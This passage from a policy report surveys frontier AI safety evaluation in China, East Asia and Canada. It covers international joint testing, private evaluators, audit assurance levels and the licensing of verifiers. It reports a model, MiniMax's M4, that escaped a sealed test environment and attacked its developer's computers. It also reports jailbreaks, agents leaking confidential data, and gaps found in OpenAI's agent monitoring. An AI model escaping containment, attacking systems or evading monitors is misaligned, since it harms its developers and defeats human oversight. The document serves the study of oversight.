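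The association has no power over developers and does not test models itself, although several of its members do. To run a joint test with China, AISI would have to work with one of those members, which could not commit the Chinese government to anything. The association's future is also uncertain. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that a new world AI body will displace it. Beijing has been promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and TC260's latest framework names it as a platform for international work on AI safety.

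### Shanghai's warning lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has published the fullest Chinese evidence on frontier risk. Its method builds on *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), named after the line on a graph along which safety and capability rise together. The paper proposed a "yellow line", an early-warning threshold that a model reaches before it becomes dangerous. Basic testing is enough until a model crosses this line, after which the developer needs much stronger evidence of safety.

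In July 2025 the laboratory turned this into a risk framework, written with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The framework uses the paper's yellow lines together with its "red lines", which mark outcomes that nobody should tolerate. An assessor considers the setting in which the model will run, who might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible. The model then falls into one of three zones:

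- green, where routine release and monitoring are enough;
- yellow, where the developer should strengthen safeguards and control who gets the model;
- red, where development or release should stop.

Shanghai AI Laboratory published the first results the same month in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. All the recent models in the study fell into the green or yellow zone.

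A second round followed in February 2026, in an update also called *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It covered 13 models, eight Chinese and five American. In one cyber test, agents in a sealed environment had to break into servers and find a hidden piece of text. They quickly solved easy and medium challenges but consistently failed those that required long planning. They seldom found another approach when a first attempt failed.

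The team also found that a model could become dishonest about unrelated subjects when only 1 to 5 percent of its training examples were bad. This matters to anyone who adapts a model with data they have not checked.

These are serious experiments, and including American models makes the results easier to compare. But the laboratory stopped adding models on 31 January 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos. The finding that agents could not sustain a long attack is already out of date. The update did not repeat the earlier biological and chemical tests. All 13 models were already available, so the results could not have influenced their release.

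The laboratory also has a conflict of interest because it builds its own Intern models, none of which was among the 13. It revised the framework in July 2026 to include more detailed red lines, but a developer that crosses one does not break any law.

### Who is independent

| Body | Main role | Power over developers | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Registers public AI services | Can refuse registration or suspend a service | State regulator |
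| TC260 | Writes standards and the governance framework | None of its own | Guided by the CAC; companies help with drafting |
| CnAISDA | Connects Chinese institutions with foreign ones | None | Several state-backed members |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tests models and publishes results | None | State-backed; develops models |
| Concordia AI | Helps write risk frameworks | None | Social enterprise; works with developers |

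Concordia AI has the best claim to be independent of both the state and the industry, but it wrote its most recent framework with a developer, Z.AI. The advice may still be good, since Z.AI publishes some of China's most capable open-weight models and knows the practical difficulties. However, Z.AI also has an interest in a framework that lets it keep publishing them.

### After the weights are public

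Many leading Chinese developers release their models as open weights, which weakens every control described so far. The CAC could order Z.AI to close its chatbot, but it could not recall a copy of the model from a server in São Paulo. The refusals trained into a model to pass the registration tests are also among the easiest things for someone who downloads the model to remove.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by Concordia AI with Z.AI, recommends that developers retrain their own model before release to strip out its safeguards, then measure what it can do. That result, rather than the behaviour of the model with its safeguards intact, should decide its risk zone. The warning thresholds should also be lower than for a closed model, because the developer cannot monitor users, block accounts or withdraw the model after release.

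Technical protection is still weak. Researchers have defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge by retraining it on as few as ten unrelated examples. Tse and colleagues consider removing hazardous material from the training data more durable, since nobody can reactivate an ability the model never learned. Even then, a user can supply the missing knowledge in a prompt.

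They recommend releasing risky models in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.AI's service, and the company published the weights last. The developer can still fix problems found in the first two stages. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are published, the developer can only help others defend themselves and ask websites to remove it.

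Developers have promoted open weights partly because cybersecurity teams can inspect and adapt them for defensive work (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). Open weights also let outsiders test models without asking permission, which is how the NIST centre examined DeepSeek's models.

Some companies have become more cautious and set their own conditions for releasing models. In December 2026 MiniMax released its M4 model with certain abilities restricted, and planned to offer them only to a small number of Chinese research institutions. According to a report in the state-run Global Times, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), the company did this because M4 had, in testing, broken modern encryption schemes with no publicly known weakness, escaped from a sealed environment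 and attacked MiniMax's own computers. The week before, DeepSeek had published a policy with stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models.

The commerce ministry can also shape technology policy through export controls, according to Asia Society, although higher-ranking bodies such as the state planning commission can step in when a case is sensitive. An export licence is not a safety test, so these controls would not by themselves change who assesses a model's risks.

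### Too many agencies for a dialogue

Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both Beijing and Washington, where the people who can test a frontier model are not the people with the power to act. In China, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) covers online content and data, the industry ministry covers industrial standards, and the state planning commission oversees investment and computing infrastructure. The ministries of public security and state security handle cybercrime and intelligence, while the armed forces have their own channel for tracking AI. No single body both evaluates frontier risks and has authority across all these fields.

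This makes it hard for China and the United States to talk about AI. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a government dialogue about AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026, although only China had formally announced it when Asia Society published its analysis. An earlier dialogue met in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel ended after the US administration changed. Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing, since diplomats and security officials ran the channel without technical institutions that had authority over models.

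The new talks face practical obstacles. The obvious American participant, the NIST centre, is a government agency, while CnAISDA is a network. The United States has put one of CnAISDA's members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on a trade blacklist. China's foreign ministry can lead the delegation but cannot instruct the planners, regulators or security services whose cooperation any agreement would need.

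Access is even more sensitive. Chinese researchers argue, reasonably, that nobody can assess a model's safety without access to it, but US officials hear this as a request for American technology. American laboratories also work closely with their government, so Chinese officials see them as part of the US security state.

Asia Society suggests that US-China talks start with the misuse of AI for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, because neither country wants that knowledge to spread. Talks on cyber risk would be harder, given American accusations of Chinese hacking and technology theft. Evaluators could probably compare test methods on published models without revealing secrets, but they would learn little about unreleased ones.

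### Strong authority, thin evidence?

China's system can look like the reverse of Britain's, with great power over companies and little published testing. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) describes China as already having a way to control releases, which seems right for services offered to the Chinese public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can keep a chatbot off the market, and its head is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, so few companies would ignore it. The courts add some pressure. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that China's highest court makes providers of generative AI liable for harm when they are at fault and that, according to official commentary, makers of more autonomous systems are expected to take more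 care.

The CAC designed its registration process to control content, and a developer can avoid it by keeping a dangerous model in-house or releasing it directly on a download site. TC260's framework is only advisory. An official who found that a model could attack a power grid would therefore have to apply rules written for another purpose or rely on informal pressure.

*Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov 2026), a Russian article about Chinese developers, reports that only nine of 857 releases, about 1 percent, had a public risk assessment before launch. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because many of the releases may have been minor models and the count excludes anything companies sent to the CAC in confidence. Sheehan and Singer's judgement in October 2025 that China lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks is firmer evidence of the problem.

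Chinese institutions have since published more, including the Shanghai results and *ForesightSafety Bench*, a frontier-risk benchmark released by a group led from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). China may also test models in secret, as the NSA does. Asia Society says China's security ministries have strong cyber expertise, but sees no sign that the technical institutes have the links with them that classified tests would require.

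The claim is therefore strongest for testing before release, where outsiders can examine almost nothing except what companies choose to disclose. The CAC could change this without a new agency by adding tests of dangerous abilities to registration and extending registration to published weights. It would then need many more evaluators, and some of the best ones work at laboratories that build models.

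## South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Canada, and the network of institutes

South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Canada have few or no frontier developers, so the models their officials worry about come mostly from American and Chinese companies. Each country has still set up a public AI safety institute. None of these institutes can demand access to a model or block a release, and of the four countries, only South Korea has a law that imposes binding duties on frontier developers.

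| | Parent body of the institute | Money and staff | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory | Six technical evaluators in September 2026 | None; the science ministry enforces the AI law |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body | About 30 people in 2025 | None; the AI law has no penalties |
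| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the university centre that became the institute | None |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a federal department | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | None |

### South Korea: a law and six evaluators

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI used in sensitive fields, transparency about generative AI, and the safety of "high-performance" AI, its term for frontier systems. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called these safety duties a world first. The claim holds only among national laws, because the EU's duties for such models had applied since August 2025 and California's since the start of January.

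Under Article 32, a developer must identify, assess and reduce risks while it builds and runs a system. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the science minister. As 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로*, explains, a government decree limits these duties to systems that meet three conditions at once:

- the developer trained the system with at least 10²⁶ operations;
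- the system uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or basic rights.

A system trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore exempt from the duties, however dangerous it is. The European Commission could designate such a model individually, but the Korean government would have to change the decree, though that is easier than amending a statute.

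The ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties, but it promised flexible enforcement and temporarily suspended fines (Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). When fines begin, the maximum will be 30 million won (about $20,000), which is one-fiftieth of California's maximum for a single violation.

Companies are also unsure what the law requires of them. In November 2026 Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at a large Seoul firm, criticised the law for leaving unclear who owes which duties. Kang added that the procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims were inadequate for accidents caused by an AI system acting on its own (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that a system can be both high-performance and high-impact, in which case two sets of rules apply.

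The act also gives the safety institute a statutory basis, which AISI lacks. But Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) reports that only six of the institute's staff do technical evaluation, compared with 34 in the United States and 200 in Britain. The British figure probably includes other staff, since AISI claims just over 100 technical people. The gap is still very large, and the Korean institute also has less money and computing power than its Japanese counterpart.

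The science ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027, but less than 30 billion won (about $20 million) on safety and trust, according to 박 (2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, wants a safety system whose benefits the public can feel, with somewhere for people to take new worries about AI (김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다*). Such a service would be useful, but it would compete with testing for attention. The ministry can already demand a developer's risk assessment, but it has very few people who could judge the tests behind it.

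### Guides, software and grants

Japan passed an AI law in 2025 to promote research and use. It asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate harmful uses and give advice, but it sets no fines. Japan's AI Safety Institute is best known for its guides, including one on what to evaluate and one on red-teaming. A Japanese bank can use the guides to test a chatbot before customers see it, but they do not help the institute obtain an unreleased model from a developer in California.

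Singapore's institute grew out of the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University and works closely with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government body that regulates and promotes the digital industry. Singapore contributes to testing mainly through software. Its free toolkit, Moonshot, runs a set of test questions on a model and scores the answers. Other governments have relied on it in joint tests. Singapore also plans to certify private testing firms, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026).

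Singapore has good relations with both American and Chinese researchers. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, and Concordia AI in Beijing supported IMDA's 2026 conference on AI safety research. The conference series produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities. According to Singapore AISI, the 2026 edition includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents.

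Canada's institute pays for much of its research through CIFAR, a research charity that funds academics, while the National Research Council carries out the government's own projects. Using CIFAR gives ministers less influence over which academic projects get money, but a grant does not give a researcher access to an unreleased model. Canada also has no frontier AI statute, because its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025.

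### The international network

These four institutes belong to a network founded in November 2024, whose other founding members were Australia, the European Union, France, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the words "safety institutes", and the United Kingdom became its coordinator (DSIT, 2025). The network has no power over developers or its own members.

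The NIST centre hosted a meeting in San Diego that month. NIST reports that the "preliminary consensus" there reflected many of the centre's own efforts, including its draft guide to automated tests. In July 2026 members met again in Seoul and completed their first shared guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which is meant for outside evaluators.

The guidance separates how a model produces its answers from how testers score them. Testers should always score in the same way, so that differences between models do not come from stricter marking. Prompts and settings can vary if the aim is to find the most each model can do, because a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another. Testers should check automated scoring against human judgement on a sample of answers.

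The guidance covers only existing tests that software can score. It leaves out agents, red-teaming, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, so two institutes could follow it exactly and still disagree about whether a model is dangerous. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) identifies agents as a priority for the next round. In a blog post on testing with limited resources, the French institute gave advice that particularly suits small teams: before testing, testers should settle which decision the result will inform and which results would change it.

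### Testing in ten languages

The network has published results from three joint exercises. Britain, Singapore and the United States ran a pilot in November 2024. Nine members, all except the United States, later tested agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking.

In between, the network tested safeguards in ten languages, including English, Japanese, Farsi and Kiswahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Another AI model judged the answers, and people who knew each language then checked them.

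Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, and jailbreaks were the most common weakness. The automated judge was less reliable than a single score would suggest, disagreeing with people on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages and on 18.9 percent in Japanese. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

The Canadian team, which annotated the Cantonese answers, found a different problem. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a helpful answer broke no law there.

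In the test of agents, the automated judges disagreed with people even more often, on 15 to 41 percent of tasks depending on the judge and the language (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

### One set of tasks, two laboratories

The best evidence on whether one country can rely on another's test comes from a smaller project by Singapore and South Korea, described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026). The two institutes agreed on 12 office and customer-service tasks, six designed by each, and gave them to agents built on three models, labelled A, B and C. Each institute ran every task ten times per model, making 360 runs per institute.

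In one task, the agent had to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes also mentioned that the agent's company might sue the other. The agent was supposed to remind its colleagues about the possible lawsuit without revealing it to the other company. For each task, the institutes wrote yes-or-no criteria to check whether the agent did the job correctly and protected the data.

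Both institutes used the same models, criteria and automated judge. But each built its own testing software, partly to see whether this would affect the findings:

- Singapore used its own in-house system, while South Korea built on AISI's Inspect.
- Singapore's agents talked directly to a simulated user, but South Korea's had to call a tool to ask that user a question.
- Singapore used imitation or locally run services, while South Korea connected some agents to live ones, including a real Slack workspace.
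- Singapore limited the number of steps an agent could take, and South Korea limited the number of messages.

These are the share of runs on Singapore's six tasks in which the agent met every criterion:

| | Singapore's software | South Korea's software |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Model B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Model C | 23.3% | 26.7% |

If a regulator had set a pass mark of 50 percent, Model B would have passed in Singapore and failed in Seoul. With 60 runs in each place, chance alone would produce a gap this large between its two scores only about once in a hundred times. The models ranked in the same order in both places, but Model B's lead over the next model shrank from 35 percentage points to about 8.

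Most of the difference was in how well Model B did the job. It met every safety criterion in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of South Korea's. This is reassuring, though not completely, because agents in the Korean set-up more often failed before they could have leaked anything. When an agent failed too early for a safety criterion to be tested, the institutes excluded that criterion from the safety score and counted it separately.

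Both institutes found that an agent could do its job well and still be unsafe. In one task, a pushy customer asked about a late laptop and demanded confidential details about the supplier. In Singapore's runs, Models A and C completed every part of the job correctly but broke at least one safety rule in every run.

### Should small states accept others' results?

A government with six evaluators could save a lot of work by accepting results from a larger institute. If AISI has already shown that a model can break into a well-defended network, Canada gains little by spending weeks confirming it.

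Developers would also benefit, since they object to repeating similar tests for every government. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 working days as a sign of adequate time for an evaluation. If all ten members of the network took that long, one after another, they would delay a launch by 200 working days, or more than nine months. If they tested at the same time, the developer would have to help ten teams at once and protect an unreleased model in ten places.

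For now the burden is mostly hypothetical, because none of the four countries requires developers to submit their models for government testing. It may become real in Australia, where the government announced plans in November 2026 for a law requiring frontier companies to undergo independent evaluation and report incidents, with a new regulator to oversee them (김). Australia will have to decide whether an evaluation by a foreign institute meets the requirement.

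Recognition depends on shared methods, and the Singaporean and Korean results suggest that agreeing on tasks and criteria is not enough. The results were more encouraging in the hacking part of the network's agent exercise, where Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia worked from a common set-up and changed one setting at a time. Seah and colleagues found that most of these changes made little difference, and that the choice of benchmark mattered most. Institutes that want to rely on each other's results should therefore share working code as well as written guidance. However, both models were weak at the harder challenges, and stronger ones may be more sensitive to the settings.

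The second government also needs to know more than the score, including which version of the model the testers used, whether the safeguards were on, and what the agent did. The Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible, except about details such as biological test data and effective jailbreaks. But another government would need some of those details to check the most serious findings, and would have to get them confidentially. The NSA's benchmark is classified, so an ally may have to accept its results without checking them.

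That trust depends partly on the first tester's interests. The NIST centre is supposed to resist foreign rules that burden American companies, so officials in Seoul might reasonably want a second opinion if the centre found an American model safe. They also have to consider whether the first tester will keep its access to models. When the White House asked companies in September 2026 to withhold models from AISI, any country relying on AISI's early tests would have lost that source too. A month earlier Ha Jung-woo, a senior Korean AI official, had warned that American export controls on frontier models could return at any time, and argued that Korea must keep building its own AI (Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Building a Korean model would not give Korea access to American ones, but it would train people who could test both.

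Joint exercises do not always give every member that experience. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's part in the three network exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises, or of whether this was their choice. Canada's example suggests that the reason is not simply a lack of money. A government whose staff have never run such a test would struggle to spot a flaw in someone else's. Adan and colleagues recommend giving each participant direct access to the models and at least one part of the exercise to lead.

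Some results also depend heavily on where people will use the model. The right answer to the copyright prompt, for example, can change with local law. In Kiswahili, the two models in the language test differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories, so a good result in English would have been a poor guide to performance in Kenya.

The case for accepting foreign results is therefore strongest for dangerous abilities such as hacking or weapons design, which vary little between countries. With six people, a small institute could focus on local languages, laws and products, and rerun a sample of the foreign tests each year to check that it can still trust the results.

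They would still need someone to act on a bad result. If AISI warned all four governments about a dangerous model tomorrow, only South Korea would have a binding frontier AI law to use. Its ministry would first have to establish that the model had used 10²⁶ operations. It could then order the developer to correct a breach of its safety duties, but the law does not treat the danger itself as a breach.

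## Private evaluators and auditors: access, payment and independence

A government with only a few evaluators could also turn to private ones. Some private evaluators now see more of the leading American developers' internal work than most governments do. Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access".

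No law required this. Anthropic chose its evaluator and could end the arrangement, so METR's access is no more secure than AISI's. Many private evaluators also take money from the companies they examine.

### A small field

Brundage and colleagues estimated from public information that probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI in January 2026. Their total includes government institutes, so the private field is smaller. They put METR at 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research, a British evaluator, at 15 to 20.

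Most private evaluators are non-profits, and many specialise. Apollo tests models for deception, SecureBio assesses biological risks, and Transluce examines models' internal workings as well as their outputs. FAR.AI and Gray Swan try to break developers' safeguards.

Larger firms are now entering the field. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture to build an evaluation practice (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). Accenture can assign far more people to a job than METR can. But it also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has other reasons to stay on good terms with developers.

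Brundage and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had lasting relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI used them less consistently. Google DeepMind often mentioned outside testers without naming them. The researchers knew of no outside testing of a Chinese model before release.

### Testing, reviewing and auditing

Private evaluators test what a model can do, review a developer's written case that its models are safe, and audit how the company works. People often group these different jobs as "third-party testing".

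METR's late-2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, is an example of the first. METR measured the model's abilities and also used private statements from OpenAI about expected progress to judge the risk from models that would soon follow. Even the best access to unreleased models was modest at that time. According to Brundage and colleagues, it consisted of querying the model remotely, reading its reasoning, trying versions without safety training, and seeing a few internal documents. Evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks, and often had only days.

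Evaluators who review a risk report judge the developer's argument, so a badly argued report can fail even if the model is safe. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for its review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

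METR published two versions of this review in May, one assessing the report as received and the other accounting for changes that Anthropic was expected to make. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the original. This was sensible, because a company that revises its report after seeing the criticism could otherwise make the reviewer look mistaken.

An audit of practices covers more than the model and the paperwork. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they had access to the company's code and internal documents and interviewed about a dozen staff. With this access, they found gaps in the system. They gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report, and METR published a public account on 22 October,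 ten weeks after the work ended.

An accurate test of a model can still mislead people about the company that developed it. An evaluator might correctly find that a developer's main chatbot is well protected while the developer's own engineers are using a more capable model with fewer safeguards. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument about the Hugging Face hack. Tests of the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to be "embedded", working inside the company with access like an employee's. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do the work itself, but its argument about timing is sound.

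Kalkar and colleagues distinguish engagements that a developer only agrees to from those it commissions and pays for. They cite METR's testimony to the Senate for the first kind, and OpenAI's external testing and Anthropic's partnership with Accenture for the second. When the developer pays, the evaluator has a clear conflict of interest. An unpaid evaluator has less to lose, but it still needs the company to invite it back, and it needs funding from someone else, usually a philanthropist.

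### Who can edit the findings

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with access similar to employees'. Companies also pledged to work with independent evaluators in a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arguments soon followed about what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets.

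Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, adds that Anthropic admitted approving new evaluators' reports and that OpenAI defended cuts made to protect confidential information. Two days after the story, Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

That promise leaves room for cuts like those Anthropic made to the evidence in METR's October assessment. A right to correct factual errors is harmless, and a right to remove secrets is often necessary. A right to approve the whole report is much more dangerous, because a company could use it to block an unwelcome conclusion without outsiders knowing.

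Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to limit this power. The company could comment on a draft, but the auditor would keep a record of the company's objections and explain how it had dealt with them. The company's board would receive the full report. If the company published only a summary, the auditor would confirm that it was fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over what had been cut.

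Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its sabotage risk report, so METR could comment on the public version's cuts in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Readers still could not see the missing text, but they got an outsider's view of whether the cuts mattered.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists other possible problems with such arrangements, such as evaluators having too few resources or the company ignoring their findings when it makes decisions.

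### Four levels of assurance

If a company announces that it has "passed an independent audit", readers need to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. A level measures how confident the auditor can be, not how safe the company is, so a thorough audit could establish with high confidence that a developer's safeguards were poor.

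| Level | Access | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can establish | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Remote access to several versions of the model; some internal information about it | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Whether one system has obvious problems | The auditor mostly takes the company's word |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial view of the model's workings; samples of logs; safety documents; interviews across the company | Several months; $1 million or more | Whether the company did what it said in the areas checked | Problems in unchecked areas, or deliberate concealment |
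| AAL-3, high | Full access to models, computing records and decisions | Several years; several million dollars a year | Whether there were major undisclosed training runs or serious gaps in safety | Sophisticated deception that defeats the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | As above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Whether the company is cheating, even if it tries hard to hide it | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

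Suppose a developer claims that it has told its auditor about every large model it has trained. At the first level, the auditor reads a signed statement to that effect. At the second, it can interview engineers and compare the statement with a sample of the company's computing records. At the third, it can track all the company's computer use and look for unexplained gaps. At the fourth, it also inspects the hardware, in case someone has forged the records.

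The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 it suggested that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if heavy investment in the methods began soon. It connects AAL-4 with arms control, because two rival states might need that much certainty before relying on an agreement about AI.

One of METR's early reviews of Anthropic has been classed as among the first audits at AAL-1. METR's reviewers said that they had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims and that a developer trying to game the review could probably have done so. The examination of OpenAI's monitoring had some features of AAL-2, such as access to internal code, but it covered only one system and lasted three weeks.

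The cost estimates are very uncertain, but money should not be the main obstacle. If an AAL-2 audit cost $2 million, auditing five developers once a year would cost $10 million, much less than AISI's annual budget. Finding enough people would be harder, since an audit of a whole company needs specialists in security, biology and management as well as AI.

### The evaluators' own standards

Eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards. They were METR, Transluce, SecureBio, RAND, AVERI, Meridian Labs, the Collective Intelligence Project and a research group at Princeton University. All are in the United States or Britain.

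The forum's first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. Brundage and colleagues and Kalkar and colleagues describe several of its terms:

- The evaluator's pay does not depend on the result.
- People who own shares in the company, or whose close relatives do, take no part in evaluating it.
- The evaluator discloses conflicts of interest, including any financial dependence on the developer.
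- The evaluator chooses its own methods and decides what counts as success or failure.
- The published account covers who did the work, its scope, and any limits on access or publication.

The last condition may be the most useful in practice, because an evaluator can meet it even when the developer refuses better terms. If a report discloses that the testers had four days and could not switch off the model's safeguards, readers can give less weight to a reassuring result.

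AEF-1 is voluntary, and an evaluator that insists on it may lose the work to one that does not. The people who wrote it also come from the organisations it covers. They know the practical problems well, but they have an interest in rules that those organisations can meet. The forum recommends standard contract terms, which would especially help small evaluators, because each would otherwise have to negotiate alone with a much richer company.

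Dependence on a few clients is one of the harder conflicts of interest to deal with. In finance, relying on one client for more than 10 or 15 percent of fees can threaten an auditor's independence. An evaluator that worked equally for five frontier developers and had no other income would get 20 percent from each. To keep each below 15 percent, it would have to earn more than a quarter of its income elsewhere, and to keep each below 10 percent, more than half. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit.

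Evaluators and developers also often share friends, former employers and beliefs about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues cite concern about an ideological "monoculture", in which neither side looks for problems that both consider unimportant. Banning evaluators from owning shares in developers would not prevent this. Some evaluators also sell products, such as Apollo's monitoring tool, Watcher. An evaluator that sold such a tool to a developer could later have to judge how well its own product worked. Kalkar and colleagues would bar verifiers from selling advice or remedies to the companies they evaluate.

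### Licensing private verifiers

The proposal for independent verification organisations (IVOs) would give official status to some private evaluators, which a public authority would have to judge competent and independent enough. A developer would choose one of them, usually pay it, and ask it to check a model or the company's safety practices against agreed criteria. In some versions, a developer that passed would get a legal benefit, such as evidence it could use in court if sued over harm.

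Politicians of both parties like the idea because it promises oversight without a large new agency. Several states have acted on it, although Kalkar and colleagues' list of measures shows that most of these laws create a supply of verifiers without requiring anyone to use them:

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio H.B. 628 | Creates a voluntary licence from the attorney general | Introduced December 2025 |
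| Virginia H.B. 797 | Orders a study of whether IVOs would be useful | Enacted April 2026 |
| Connecticut H.B. 5222 | Sets up a pilot with up to five approved IVOs | Enacted May 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Would have had the NIST centre license IVOs to audit developers twice a year | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Would require the largest developers to use an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department every six months | Introduced July 2026 |
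| California S.B. 813 | Sets up an official designation for IVOs, which they must obtain by 2028 | Enacted September 2026 |
| California A.B. 1405 | Requires AI auditors to register by 2029 | Enacted September 2026 |

Among the enacted laws, only Illinois's separate audit requirement compels frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. Under California's S.B. 813, a developer can ignore the designated verifiers.

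Connecticut gives companies a reason to take part by letting those whose AI systems pass verification use the result as evidence in a civil case, for instance if a customer claims the company was careless. This might persuade a cautious business to pay for a check, but it also makes a favourable result more valuable, which increases the temptation to find a lenient verifier.

Brundage and colleagues warn against giving developers broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits. They think the case for protection is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way the developer could not have prevented even by following best practice. Limiting protection to such cases would leave developers liable for harm they could have avoided.

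The verifiers may need protection too. A small non-profit could not survive a lawsuit from a developer whose share price had fallen after a bad report, so it might refuse to examine the riskiest systems. The June draft in Congress would have given IVOs immunity except for wilful misconduct. That seems too generous, because people harmed by a very careless verifier could not have sued it. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors that follow established good practice.

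### Momentum ahead of design

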